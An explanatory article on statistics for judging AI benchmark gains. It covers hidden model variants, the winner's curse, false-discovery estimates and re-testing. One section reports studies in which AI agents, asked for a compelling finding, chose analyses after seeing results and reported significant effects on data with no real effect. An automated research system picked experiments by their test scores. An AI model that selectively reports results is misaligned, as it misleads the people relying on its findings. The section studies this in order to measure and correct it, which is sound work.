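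Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could affect its score. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, and that any company may submit as many variants as it likes, if capacity allows.

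Both sides can be right about the noise. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 17 points between identical models could easily arise by chance. But a company that publishes its highest score is selecting for this noise. The best of 27 independent scores is on average two standard errors above the mean, so if a company tested 27 copies of one model, the published score would be too high by roughly 20 points.

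Real variants also differ in quality, so the highest score can reflect a better model as well as chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that difference may be real. Their simulations of picking the best variant don't separate quality from chance. The paper also summarizes the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

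Under a policy last updated in April 2026, Arena (as the site is now called) requires companies to confirm in writing that a model they test before release is identical to the one they will release. A company can still comply if it tests several variants and releases whichever scored best.

### Why similar variants inflate less

The chance of a false gain is 75% if the 27 comparisons are independent, which is unlikely. If the 27 variants were identical, the chance would stay at 5%, as in the earlier case of ten identical p-values. Variants of one model usually fall between these extremes.

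They also share a comparator, which alone gives their leads a correlation of 0.5 if all the models' scores are independent and equally noisy. With equally correlated, normally distributed leads, the chance that at least one of 27 passes at 0.05 is:

| Correlation between leads | Chance of a false gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 15% |
| 1 | 5% |

Correlation makes lucky results coincide, so fewer repetitions contain a false gain. But at any correlation below 1, each extra variant still adds something.

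### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

A reader usually knows neither the number of variants nor their correlation. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand before it stopped being significant. Their null hypothesis is that no variant is truly better than the comparator. The chance of a false gain is highest when every variant is exactly as good as the comparator, so they calculate it for that case. If z is the lead divided by its standard error, and r is the correlation between leads, the probability that the best of k variants reaches z or more is:

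P = 1 − E[ Φ( (z − √r · G) / √(1 − r) )ᵏ ]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and G is a standard normal variable for the luck that all the leads share. For a given value of G, the remaining luck is independent between variants, so the probability that all k variants stay below z is the probability for one variant raised to the power k. The formula then averages over G.

The correlation r depends on how closely the variants' scores correlate with each other (ρ_w) and with the comparator's (ρ_b):

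r = (1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b) / (2 − 2ρ_b)

The reader can estimate ρ_b from published answers, but not ρ_w. So Yang and Chen assume a minimum for ρ_w and find the largest k for which P is at most 0.05. They plot this k for every possible minimum and call the result a sensitivity curve. If the curve shows 17 variants at a correlation of 0.56, the lead remains significant with up to 17 hidden variants, provided that every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the laboratory tried.

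For ρ_b = 0.5 and three illustrative values of ρ_w between 0.42 and 0.71, testing 27 variants requires the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent tries. The lead must be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a single variant and 2.9 under a Bonferroni correction for 27.

The measured correlation between model variants depends on how their scores are combined and resampled. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five variants of a small open model and scored them on MMLU and GSM8K. Over all questions pooled, the typical correlation between two variants was 0.90. For the average of the two benchmark scores, which the leaderboard uses to rank models, it was 0.46. GSM8K supplies only 9% of the questions, but its small size makes its score noisy, so it accounts for 91% of the random variation in the average. The variants also agree much less on GSM8K than on MMLU. When Yang and Chen resampled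 MMLU by subject instead of by question, the correlation rose to 0.92.

They applied the method to two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows the leads they examined most closely, assuming 27 hidden variants and a minimum correlation of 0.56.

| Claim | Lead in standard errors | Passes without correction | Passes Bonferroni | Passes Yang and Chen's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, first place | 2.61 | yes | no | no |
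| Version 1, second place | 3.26 | yes | yes | model does not apply |
| Version 1, third place | 1.81 | yes | no | no |
| Version 2, first place | 2.44 | yes | no | no |
| Version 2, fourth place | 3.01 | yes | yes | yes |

The third-place claim fails with as few as three hidden variants. First place on version 1 depends on the assumed correlation, and withstands 27 variants only if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.69. That minimum rises to 0.85 once Yang and Chen allow for the fact that they estimated ρ_b and the standard error from the winner's own selected results. Among public model families, the highest minimum they measured on the same score was 0.79. (The 27 is only a reference value, since Singh and colleagues found it on a different leaderboard.)

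However, unreported variants matter for very few of the claims, because most had no statistical support even without accounting for them. Yang and Chen tested 394 leads of one model over the next on version 1, and 391 were not significant at the 0.05 level before any correction for selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

Many of the 391 rankings are probably correct, but the gaps between the models are too small for the leaderboard to detect. Neighbors in a list of 395 models will inevitably have similar scores, and a test at 0.05 detects a true gap of half a standard error only about 13% of the time. Yang and Chen use the label "not margin-certified" and do not call any claim refuted.

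Passing the test shows that some variant beats the comparator, though not necessarily the published one. The same threshold still limits the overall chance of accepting a published model that is no better than the comparator. The calculation assumes that the laboratory fixed its candidates before seeing any scores, so it does not hold if the laboratory used benchmark results to design the next variant.

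### The winner's curse

Selecting the highest score also introduces an upward bias, called the winner's curse. This bias affects public leaderboards even if every laboratory submits only one model, because the top model's score probably reflects luck as well as ability.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias by resampling a benchmark's tasks. Their method works as follows:

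1. Draw m tasks at random, with replacement, from the N tasks in the benchmark. They use m = N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500.
2. Rank all the models on the drawn tasks.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all N tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
4. Repeat thousands of times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N).

The last step is necessary because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. The method draws fewer than N tasks because an ordinary bootstrap treats the observed gaps between models as real. If two equally good models happen to score 79% and 78%, the first would score higher in too many resamples, and the estimated bias would be too small. In smaller samples, noise is large compared with such gaps, so the method treats models with similar scores almost as ties.

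SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries and 500 tasks, and two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. Subtracting the estimated inflation of 0.9 points lowers their scores to 78.3%. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, typically by 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation.

Those seven records may still be real gains. The 0.9-point estimate is for the leaders in a February 2026 snapshot, when there were more entries than for most of 2025. The previous record was also a winning score and presumably too high, so part of the inflation cancels when we compare one record with the last. But an increase this small is weak evidence of progress by itself. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks, the two leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-ranked entry came first 26% of the time.

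The inflation is larger on small benchmarks with many similar models. Across 14 benchmarks, it ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50 tasks. Halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winner's score fell by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, it reduced the average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of an individual winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. So the correction removes most of the average bias, but is little help in judging whether a particular winner was lucky.

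The inflation estimate uses only the models on the leaderboard. If a laboratory privately scored 27 variants and submitted one, the other 26 are missing from the data and the estimate is probably too low. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases that their method does not cover.

A similar bias can distort a whole literature. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, examined studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. Reported accuracy in these studies falls as the number of patients rises, although larger datasets should produce more accurate models. They attribute this to small studies overfitting more and having noisier results, and to researchers publishing the high ones.

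One study estimated how accurate the methods could really become, using a model in which accuracies below some unknown cutoff go unpublished. The estimate for schizophrenia was 73%, with an interval of 70% to 81%, and a separate study of 1,100 people reported 80%. The estimate for autism was 87%, with an interval of 80% to 93%, but a study of 1,026 people reported only 75%, so the correction for unpublished results was apparently too small.

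### Analyses by AI agents

Automation makes selection much easier. An AI agent can try dozens of prompts, metrics or random seeds in an afternoon and report only one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that they now routinely run significance tests but typically keep no record of the comparisons they discard.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often this produces false findings. They simulated a 2,000-person trial of a job-support program that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a result with p at or below 0.05 in 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%. A researcher would have to pick the best of about 76 independent tests to reach 98%.

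Luna's calculations were mostly correct. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran its programs on new data with no effect, the programs gave a significant result about 5% of the time, as they should. The error came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but this didn't help because they had chosen which comparisons to correct for after looking at the data.

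Unlike a human researcher, an agent can repeat its work without remembering the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues reran Luna on random subsamples of the data and recorded how often it chose the original analysis again. Let u be the original p-value, a₁ the share of reruns that chose the analysis when it looked at least as significant as before, and a₀ the share that chose it when it looked less so. Then:

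corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If the agent's choice of analysis doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. If the agent chooses the analysis only when the result looks good, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, Luna reported p = 0.012. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favorable reruns and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones, so the corrected p-value is 0.030.

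On the simulated trials, the correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5%, but it required 640 reruns per dataset and reduced power somewhat. When the program had a real effect, the corrected test detected it 50% of the time using 240 reruns, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. Nobody seems to have tried this on benchmark gains, but a laboratory could rerun its agent on random subsets of items in the same way.

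More direct evidence comes from machine-learning research, although it concerns older systems. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gave two automated research systems sets of five finished experiments to choose from. When the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score, one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, picked it 82% of the time. After the researchers reversed the order of the test scores, it picked that experiment only 31.5% of the time. In 49% of trials, up from none before the reversal, it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, which now had the best test score. When test scores influence the choice, the chosen experiment's test score is no longer an unbiased estimate of its performance.

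Agents do not always select this way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers had agents write two machine-learning papers, and the researchers then read all the code and model outputs. They found no hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped marketable claims in favor of negative ones. Seven of 11 people asked had expected cherry-picking. Two papers are too few to establish how common cherry-picking is, but the contrast with Luna suggests that it depends heavily on what the agent is asked to deliver.

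Findings about particular models also go out of date quickly. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reported that agents with different political personas reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. Yet Luna also reported a significant effect in 98% of datasets with no real effect.

### Logs, fixed candidates and fresh items

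The most informative remedy is a log of every attempt, including failed ones. A count of variants is enough for a Bonferroni correction. If the log also contains each variant's answer to each item, a reader can measure the correlation between variants instead of assuming it, and test them all together with a smaller correction. Logs also help with automated research. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a language model judged whether projects had reported only their best test results. It classified 53.5% of projects correctly from the paper alone, close to guessing, and 70% with logs and code. It still missed a third of the projects that had done this and wrongly flagged 27% of those that hadn't.

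A laboratory can also measure its own false-positive rate. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, recommend running the whole research procedure, including the selection of results, on a case where the effect is absent. For benchmark gains, a laboratory could give its team or agent many copies of one model under different names and count how often the team or agent reports an improvement. This would capture the effect of every choice in the procedure without the laboratory having to model how people or agents make those choices.

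Fixing the candidates and the analysis in advance limits the search itself. This is difficult when a language model does the measuring, for example by judging answers, because a researcher can try many judge prompts before registering one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the full procedure and running it on the next eligible model to be released, which nobody can have tried yet. The paper tested 11 configurations on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. When a configuration produced a false effect with one model, the effect disappeared with the next model in about 73% of cases. In a preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared. This is a large reduction, but more than a quarter of the false effects in the main test survived, so the method does not replace a 5% error limit.

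Testing on fresh items gives a stronger guarantee. If a laboratory picks its best variant on one set of items and tests only that variant on another, the p-value from the second set is valid no matter how many variants there were or how similar they are. It remains valid even if the laboratory used earlier scores to design later variants, a case that Yang and Chen's method excludes.

This leaves fewer items for the final test. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 independent items, and each variant's results differ from the comparator's on 20% of them. The standard error of a lead is then 1 point. The table gives the smallest real gain that each approach would detect with 80% power, assuming the laboratory picks the variant with that gain.

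| Approach | Lead needed to pass | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| One variant, chosen in advance | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Best of 27, Yang and Chen's threshold | 2.3 to 2.8 | 3.2 to 3.6 |
| Best of 27, Bonferroni | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Best of 27 on half the items, tested on the other half | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Splitting the items reduces statistical power about as much as the corrections do, but requires no assumptions about the hidden variants. The second half remains a valid test only until someone uses its scores to choose or improve a model. If the winning variant fails on that half and the laboratory then tries its second-best variant on the same items, it is again picking the best of several.

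## Estimating the share of false leads from published results

Logs and fresh items require a laboratory's cooperation, but a reader who has only the published papers can still try to estimate what share of the reported gains are false leads, though not which ones. The false-share formula requires the power of the tests, which papers seldom give, and π₀, the base rate of no gain, which they almost never give. Statisticians who study medicine have instead used published p-values to estimate the false share or set an upper limit on it. Few AI papers print p-values, so AI researchers have used scores and test-set sizes.

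### Fitting a mixture to significant p-values

Useless changes give evenly spread p-values, so half of those that pass at 0.05 have p-values between 0.025 and 0.05. Real improvements mostly give much smaller p-values, so a literature with many results just under 0.05 probably contains many false claims.

Jager and Leek (2014), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, turned this idea into a model with two parts:

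f(p) = F · Uniform(0, 0.05) + (1 − F) · Beta(a, b), cut off at 0.05

F is the share of significant results that are false. The Beta distribution is a flexible curve that can pile up near zero, as the p-values of real effects do, and a and b control its shape. To fit the model, a computer does the following:

1. Start with a guess for F, a and b.
2. For each p-value, calculate the probability that it came from the flat part of the model.
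3. Set F to the average of these probabilities, and refit the curve, giving more weight to the p-values that probably came from real effects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Many papers print "P < 0.01" or round 0.013 to 0.01. For these, the model adds up the probability of every p-value that the authors could have reported that way.

Jager and Leek searched the abstracts of all 77,430 papers that five leading medical journals published between 2000 and 2010, and found 5,322 p-values. (They also give 5,322 as the number of abstracts with at least one p-value, so at least one of these counts must be wrong.) They estimated F at 14%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Estimates for individual journals ranged from 11% for the New England Journal of Medicine to 19% for The Lancet, and there was no significant trend over the decade. A later paper, *High-throughput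 analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area*, found higher rates in cancer journals than in general medical ones, and lower rates in journals with more citations per paper.

The method's main difficulty is that a real effect in a weak test produces p-values much like those of no effect. For a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic, the share of significant p-values above 0.025 is:

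| Source of the significant p-values | Share above 0.025 |
|---|---|
| No real effect | 50% |
| No real effect, smallest of 20 independent p-values | 38% |
| Real effect, 20% power | 38% |
| Real effect, 50% power | 25% |
| Real effect, 80% power | 12% |

Suppose a quarter of the significant p-values in some literature are above 0.025. A third of the claims could be false and the rest true, from tests with 80% power, or all of them could be true, from tests with 50% power. The smallest p-values help separate these cases, since 23% would be below 0.001 in the first case and 15% in the second. But power varies between real studies, which makes the cases harder to tell apart.

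The second and third rows are a more serious problem. If researchers try 20 analyses of a useless treatment and report the smallest p-value, their results look much like those from a weak test of a real effect, and the model will classify many of them as true.

### The objections and the replies

The journal *Biostatistics* printed the paper with comments from other statisticians. Card and Srivastava (2014) went through the main objections in a report for a statistics course, *Summary and discussion of "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False"*.

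Several objections concerned the data. Yoav Benjamini and Yotam Hechtlinger checked a sample of the papers and found that a typical one had about 24 p-values in its full text but only two in its abstract. In about 76% of papers, the abstract included the smallest p-value. An estimate from abstracts is therefore close to the case of picking the smallest p-value out of 20. Ioannidis pointed out that p-values in the same abstract are often not independent, because they come from minor variations of a single analysis. Steven Goodman objected to mixing main results with secondary and exploratory ones, which are probably false more often. Also, 52% of the studies were randomized trials or systematic reviews, which are among the most reliable kinds of medical research and make up a much smaller share of the whole literature.

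Card and Srivastava note that the analysis seems to have left out a large peak of p-values at exactly 0.05, although the papers called almost all of these results significant. Including them raises the estimate from 14% to about 21%.

Other critics questioned the model. Andrew Gelman and Keith O'Rourke objected to borrowing it from genomics, where genes divide fairly sharply into those that matter and those that do not. Effects in medical research vary more continuously, and many are small. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues tested the assumption that p-values are evenly spread when treatments have no effect. They applied three common observational study designs to drugs and outcomes with no known link, and the p-values were far from evenly spread. On those data, the model drastically underestimated the share of false leads.

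Leek had already answered some of this in *Why I disagree with Andrew Gelman's critique of my paper* (2013), a reply to a blog post. He argued that if no effect is ever exactly zero, all published research is true by Ioannidis's definition. He also said that repeating the studies, which Gelman had expected the paper to do, would have raised other problems, such as what counts as a successful repeat, and that Gelman had given no data on how often medical researchers search for significant results. Leek also ran a simulation in which every researcher reported only the smallest of 20 p-values, and said that the estimates remained fairly accurate when the true share of false leads was near 14%. The published paper includes this simulation and concedes that the method underestimates the false share in it, though by less when that share is small.

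The reply on data is fair to Gelman's original post but not to the comments in *Biostatistics*, several of which included new data. In *Is most science false?* (2013), Leek welcomed the new data. He still thought it unlikely that most published research is false, but added that the answer probably depends on the definition of "false", the field and the type of journal. In *Is most published research really false?* (2016), Leek and Jager called the true rate in medicine unknown. They described the few empirical estimates as "shaky" but noted that all were below half.

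Gelman objected more to the method than to the conclusion, since he accepted that most medical research may well be true. In *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), he rejected classifying findings as true or false, partly because a statistical claim is often only loosely connected to the scientific hypothesis it is meant to support.

"False" is easier to define for benchmark gains, because the claim is just that one system scores higher than another on some set of tasks. But on any benchmark of ordinary size, a real improvement of a tenth of a point gives almost evenly spread p-values, so the mixture model would count most such improvements as false. F is therefore closer to the share of claims without a detectable gain than to the share without any gain.

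### An upper limit from the share of tests that pass

In his 1989 work on statistical discoveries, Soric also showed how to set an upper limit on the share of discoveries that are false without distinguishing weak effects from absent ones. His method requires only the discovery rate, which is the share of all tests performed that came out significant.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes at 0.05 and 30 pass. The false share would be highest if the tests had 100% power. Every real improvement would then pass, and all 70 failures would be useless changes. Since 95% of useless changes fail, there must have been 70/0.95 = 73.7 of them, of which 3.7 passed by luck. At most about 3.7 of the 30 accepted claims are therefore false, which is 12%. In general:

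maximum false share = (1 − discovery rate) / discovery rate · α / (1 − α)

If power is lower, some of the 70 failures were real improvements, so there were fewer useless changes that could pass by luck. The false share is 11% with 80% power and 7% with 50% power. With 30% power it is zero, because real improvements alone would account for the 30 passes.

| Discovery rate | Maximum false share at α = 0.05 |
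|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 15% | 30% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 100% |

A laboratory that wants to be sure its false share is at most 5% therefore needs slightly more than half of its tested changes to pass. (These are expected values, so a small set of tests can do worse by luck.)

The bound also assumes that useless changes pass only 5% of the time. In the earlier example with a design effect of 1.9, they pass 12% of the time if the laboratory ignores clusters of related items. At a discovery rate of 30%, this raises the maximum share of false leads from 12% to 32%.

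A laboratory with a complete log of its tests can calculate its discovery rate by counting, but this method doesn't work for journal readers because failed tests are less likely to be published.

### Estimating the discovery rate before selection

Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of (Randomized) Clinical Trials in Medical Journals*, estimated the missing failures with a method called z-curve. The method estimates the tests' power from the significant results, then calculates how many attempts would have been needed to produce those results.

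Z-curve converts each significant p-value into a z-score, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. Z-scores from tests with equal power follow a normal curve whose center depends on that power. Z-curve fits a weighted mixture of several such curves, each cut off at the significance threshold, to the observed z-scores. Because the mixture allows for many levels of power, it describes a varied literature better than a single Beta curve does.

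Suppose the fit attributes 50 of 100 significant results to tests with 80% power and 50 to tests with 20% power. The first group implies 50/0.8 = 62.5 attempts and the second implies 50/0.2 = 250. So 100 of about 312 attempts were significant, a discovery rate of 32%, and Soric's formula gives an upper limit of 11% for the share of significant results that are false.

The estimate depends heavily on the weakest tests. If the second group had 10% power, its significant results would imply 500 attempts, the discovery rate would fall to 18%, and the limit would rise to 24%. Yet the significant p-values would look similar, with 45% of those in that group above 0.025 instead of 38%, so z-curve needs a large sample and gives wide intervals.

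Schimmack and Bartoš also collected new data, in ways that answered several of the earlier objections:

| Problem with the earlier data | Change | Critics who had raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed types of study | Used only abstracts labeled as clinical trials or randomized trials | Goodman; Ioannidis; Gelman and O'Rourke |
| Missed p-values in unusual notation | Improved the search program | Ioannidis |
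| Left out abstracts that give only confidence intervals | Used the intervals | Ioannidis; Benjamini and Hechtlinger |
| Covered only very selective journals | Added PLoS Medicine for comparison | Goodman |
| Counted several related p-values from one abstract | Picked one per abstract at random | Goodman |

They found usable results in 6,056 abstracts published since 2000. The estimated discovery rate was 30%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 41%, and the estimated maximum share of false discoveries was 13%, with an interval of 8% to 21%. The interval for this maximum is wider for four of the five journals and narrower only for The Lancet, at 5% to 11%. JAMA's estimated maximum was 29%, with an interval of 15% to 55%.

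In the abstracts, 69.7% of results were significant. Using that figure as the discovery rate would have given a maximum false discovery rate of 2%, so correcting for missing nonsignificant results raises the limit about sixfold.

Jager and Leek's own model gave 19% on the new data, with an interval of 17% to 20%. In simulations with realistic power, Schimmack and Bartoš found that this model usually overestimates the false share. The overestimate partly offset data that made the false share look too low, which may be why the original 14% was so close to the new figure.

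These results contradict the title of Ioannidis's paper more than its calculations. For a large randomized trial with 80% power, even odds of a real effect and little bias, his formula predicts that 15% of positive findings are false. He predicted the highest false shares for small exploratory studies, and neither analysis includes many of those.

Two of the objections still apply to the new estimate. The p-values come from abstracts, which tend to report the most favorable ones, and z-curve assumes that treatments with no effect produce evenly spread p-values. Simulations showed that z-curve can underestimate the false share when the true share is above 40% and many papers report p-values only as limits, such as "P < 0.05".

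### Working from scores and test-set sizes

Both methods need p-values, which AI papers rarely provide. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) covers 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. Of these, 126 were about classifying images, for example as healthy or diseased, and 221 were about segmentation, or outlining an organ or tumor. More than 80% of the papers had the best method's score in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test.

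For each paper with enough information, Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was actually at least as good as the first. They call this the probability of a false claim.

For classification, they started from the number of test images n and the two accuracies. They also needed the share of images that both methods got right, which they call congruence and which papers do not report. Subtracting the congruence from each accuracy and multiplying by n gives x₁, the number of images that only the first method got right, and x₂, the number that only the second got right. The calculation then has three steps:

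1. Before looking at the results, treat every possible division of the images between "only the first right", "only the second right", "both right" and "both wrong" as equally likely. This is a flat prior.
2. Update on the results. The true shares for the first two categories then follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to 1, with parameters x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1 and n − x₁ − x₂ + 2.
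3. Draw many random values from this distribution and count how often the second method's share is at least as large as the first's.

For segmentation, the usual score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well a predicted outline overlaps with an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. If μ̂_A and μ̂_B are the average scores, s_A and s_B their standard deviations across images, and r the correlation between them, the probability of a false claim is the chance that a t-distributed variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below:

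√n · (μ̂_B − μ̂_A) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)

The typical segmentation paper had 62 test images and a lead of 0.01. If the two methods' per-image scores each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.67, the probability that the lead is false is 17%.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers studied | 126 | 221 |
| Papers with enough information for the calculation | 43 | 131 |
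| Typical number of test images | 500 | 62 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of the 174 papers that gave enough information, not of all 347. Segmentation papers did better, even with fewer images, because each image yields a detailed score instead of a single right or wrong answer. A classification paper would need at least 4,000 images, eight times the typical 500, to support a lead of 1 percentage point in accuracy.

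### How much depends on the assumed agreement

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated congruence by running five models on 12 other medical tasks. They applied the median, 0.67, to every classification paper unless the paper's accuracies made that value impossible.

Two methods with an average accuracy above 83.5% must both be right on more than 67% of images. Suppose one method gets 85% of 500 images right and the other gets 84%. They fail on 15% and 16%, so even if they never fail on the same image, both are right on 69%. The procedure then uses 69%, which assumes that no image is hard for both methods. In practice many images are hard for both, so the methods would disagree less often than the procedure assumes, and the one-point lead would be stronger evidence.

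| Share of images that both get right | Images on which they disagree | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 69%, as the procedure assumes | 155 | 34% |
| 80% | 45 | 23% |
| 83% | 15 | 11% |

The probability is above 5% in every row but above 30% only in the first. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated their analysis with congruences of 0.47 and 0.83 and say that their conclusions held. This is convincing support for the broad finding that most classification papers lack good evidence for their claims, but the 58% figure probably depends more on the assumed congruence.

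### Why 86% of papers is not 86% false claims

The 86% is the share of classification papers whose probability of a false claim is above 5%. If 100 papers each had a probability of 6%, all would be above 5%, but we would expect only six of the claims to be false. With a flat prior, this probability nearly equals a one-sided p-value. So the finding is roughly that 86% of these leads would fail a one-sided test at 0.05. Yang and Chen found much the same for 391 of 394 leads on a public leaderboard.

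We can estimate the share of false claims by averaging each claim's probability of being false. If two claims have probabilities of 10% and 40%, we expect 0.5 false claims, or 25% of the two. Christodoulou and colleagues do not give this average, but we can calculate its range from their figures. Among the classification papers, 14% have a probability between 0 and 5%, 28% between 5% and 30%, and 58% between 30% and 50%, so the average is between 19% and 38%. For the segmentation papers, it is between 9% and 23%.

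These averages are correct only if the flat prior describes the field. It treats a true lead of 20 points as no less plausible than one of half a point, and a new method as no more likely to be better than worse. With other priors, the lead of 85% to 84% gives quite different results, even if we keep the assumption that the methods disagree on 155 images:

| Belief about the true gain before seeing the scores | Probability of a false claim |
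|---|---|
| Flat prior | 34% |
| Average of 0 points, standard deviation of 1 point | 44% |
| Average of 1 point, standard deviation of 1 point | 14% |

If nine in ten new methods bring no improvement, a small lead is more likely to be false than true. Christodoulou and colleagues say the probability that a lead is false cannot exceed 50% by definition, because the first method scored higher, but this limit comes from the prior.

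In an extreme case, the average can be far below the true share. Suppose every new method is exactly as good as its rival, and authors publish whenever their own method happens to score higher. All the claims are then false leads, but the calculated probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 50%, so their average would be only 25%.

In that extreme case, 90% of papers would have a probability above 5%, and 40% would have one above 30%. Only 53% of the segmentation papers are above 5% and 25% are above 30%, so many of their gains are presumably real. Among the classification papers, 58% are above 30%, more than the 40% that luck alone would produce. Two likely reasons are that the assumed congruence exaggerates the noise and that the calculation compares the two best methods in each table, which tend to have similar scores when there are many methods.

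### What AI benchmark papers allow

Card and Srivastava tried the mixture method on machine learning. They searched the full text of NIPS (now NeurIPS) papers from 2000 to 2012 and found only about 100 p-values, partly because "p" in these papers usually stands for a probability. They estimated the false share at about 38%.

That figure is weak evidence about benchmark gains. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it usually does, Jager and Leek's standard deviation of 1 point for 5,322 p-values becomes about 7 points for 100. The few papers that printed p-values were probably not typical, their p-values may not have concerned benchmarks, and the newest paper is from 2012.

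Scores and numbers of items are much easier to find, so the approach of Christodoulou and colleagues suits benchmark papers best. It works even better where a leaderboard publishes each model's answers, because a reader can then measure how often two models agree instead of assuming it. The approach estimates the strength of the evidence for each lead. To estimate the share of leads that are false, a reader also needs π₀ and the rule authors used to decide what to report.

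The following example shows how much the reporting rule and the choice among versions matter. Suppose many groups each test a change on a benchmark of 500 independent items, and their model and the comparator disagree on 20% of the items, so the standard error of a lead is 2 points. Some of the changes bring a real gain of 2 points and the rest do nothing. The groups may report a gain only if p is at or below 0.05, or whenever their model scores higher. They may test one version of the model, or pick the best-scoring of five equally good versions.

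| What the groups report | Reported if there is no gain | Reported if there is a real gain | False share, π₀ = 0.1 | False share, π₀ = 0.5 | False share, π₀ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version, if p ≤ 0.05 | 5% | 26% | 2% | 16% | 63% |
| Best of five, if p ≤ 0.05 | 17% | 58% | 3% | 22% | 72% |
| One version, if it leads | 50% | 84% | 6% | 37% | 84% |
| Best of five, if it leads | 83% | 99% | 9% | 46% | 88% |

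The false shares come from the usual formula, with the first two columns in place of α and power. The 83% is the chance that at least one of five versions beats the comparator when all six are equally good and their errors are independent and equally large. Each of the six is then equally likely to score highest, so a version beats the comparator five times out of six.

When half of the changes work, the false share ranges from 16% to 46% depending on the reporting rule. Raising π₀ from 0.1 to 0.9 has a larger effect in every row. The third row is probably the closest to a field where most papers claim a gain and few run a test, and in that row the false share could be anywhere from 6% to 84%.

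Averaging the flat-prior probabilities would barely reflect differences in the true share of false leads. In the third row, the average would be 16% when the true share is 6%, 19% when it is 37%, and 24% when it is 84%. Reported leads are somewhat larger when more of the changes work, but noise hides most of this difference when the standard error is as large as the real gain.

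## Testing reported gains again on new data

A researcher can directly measure the share of reported gains that are false by rerunning a sample of the comparisons on new test items. This takes more work than inferring the share from published scores, and a re-test with low statistical power can make real gains look false.

### Drawing a sample and counting failures

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the gains reported at one conference are false leads. The re-test would have these steps:

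1. List every gain that the accepted papers claim, and draw 100 at random.
2. For each, write down the two systems, the benchmark and the direction of the claim.
3. Fix one protocol for all of them, including the software, the prompts and the number of runs.
4. Run both systems on fresh items from the same source as the benchmark, which nobody used to build or choose either system.
5. Compute a one-sided p-value for each gain and count those that fail at 0.05.

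If 50 of the 100 gains fail, the failure rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60%. Halving the width of that interval would require retesting about 400 gains.

The researcher has to test the comparator on the new items too, because those items may be harder than the old ones. If the researcher tested only the new system and compared its score with the comparator's published score, harder items could hide a real gain.

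Some gains cannot be tested because the model or code is not public. Leaving them out could make the false share look too low, since teams that share their work may also be more careful. If 30 of the 100 gains cannot be tested and 14 of the other 70 are false, the false share of all 100 could be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

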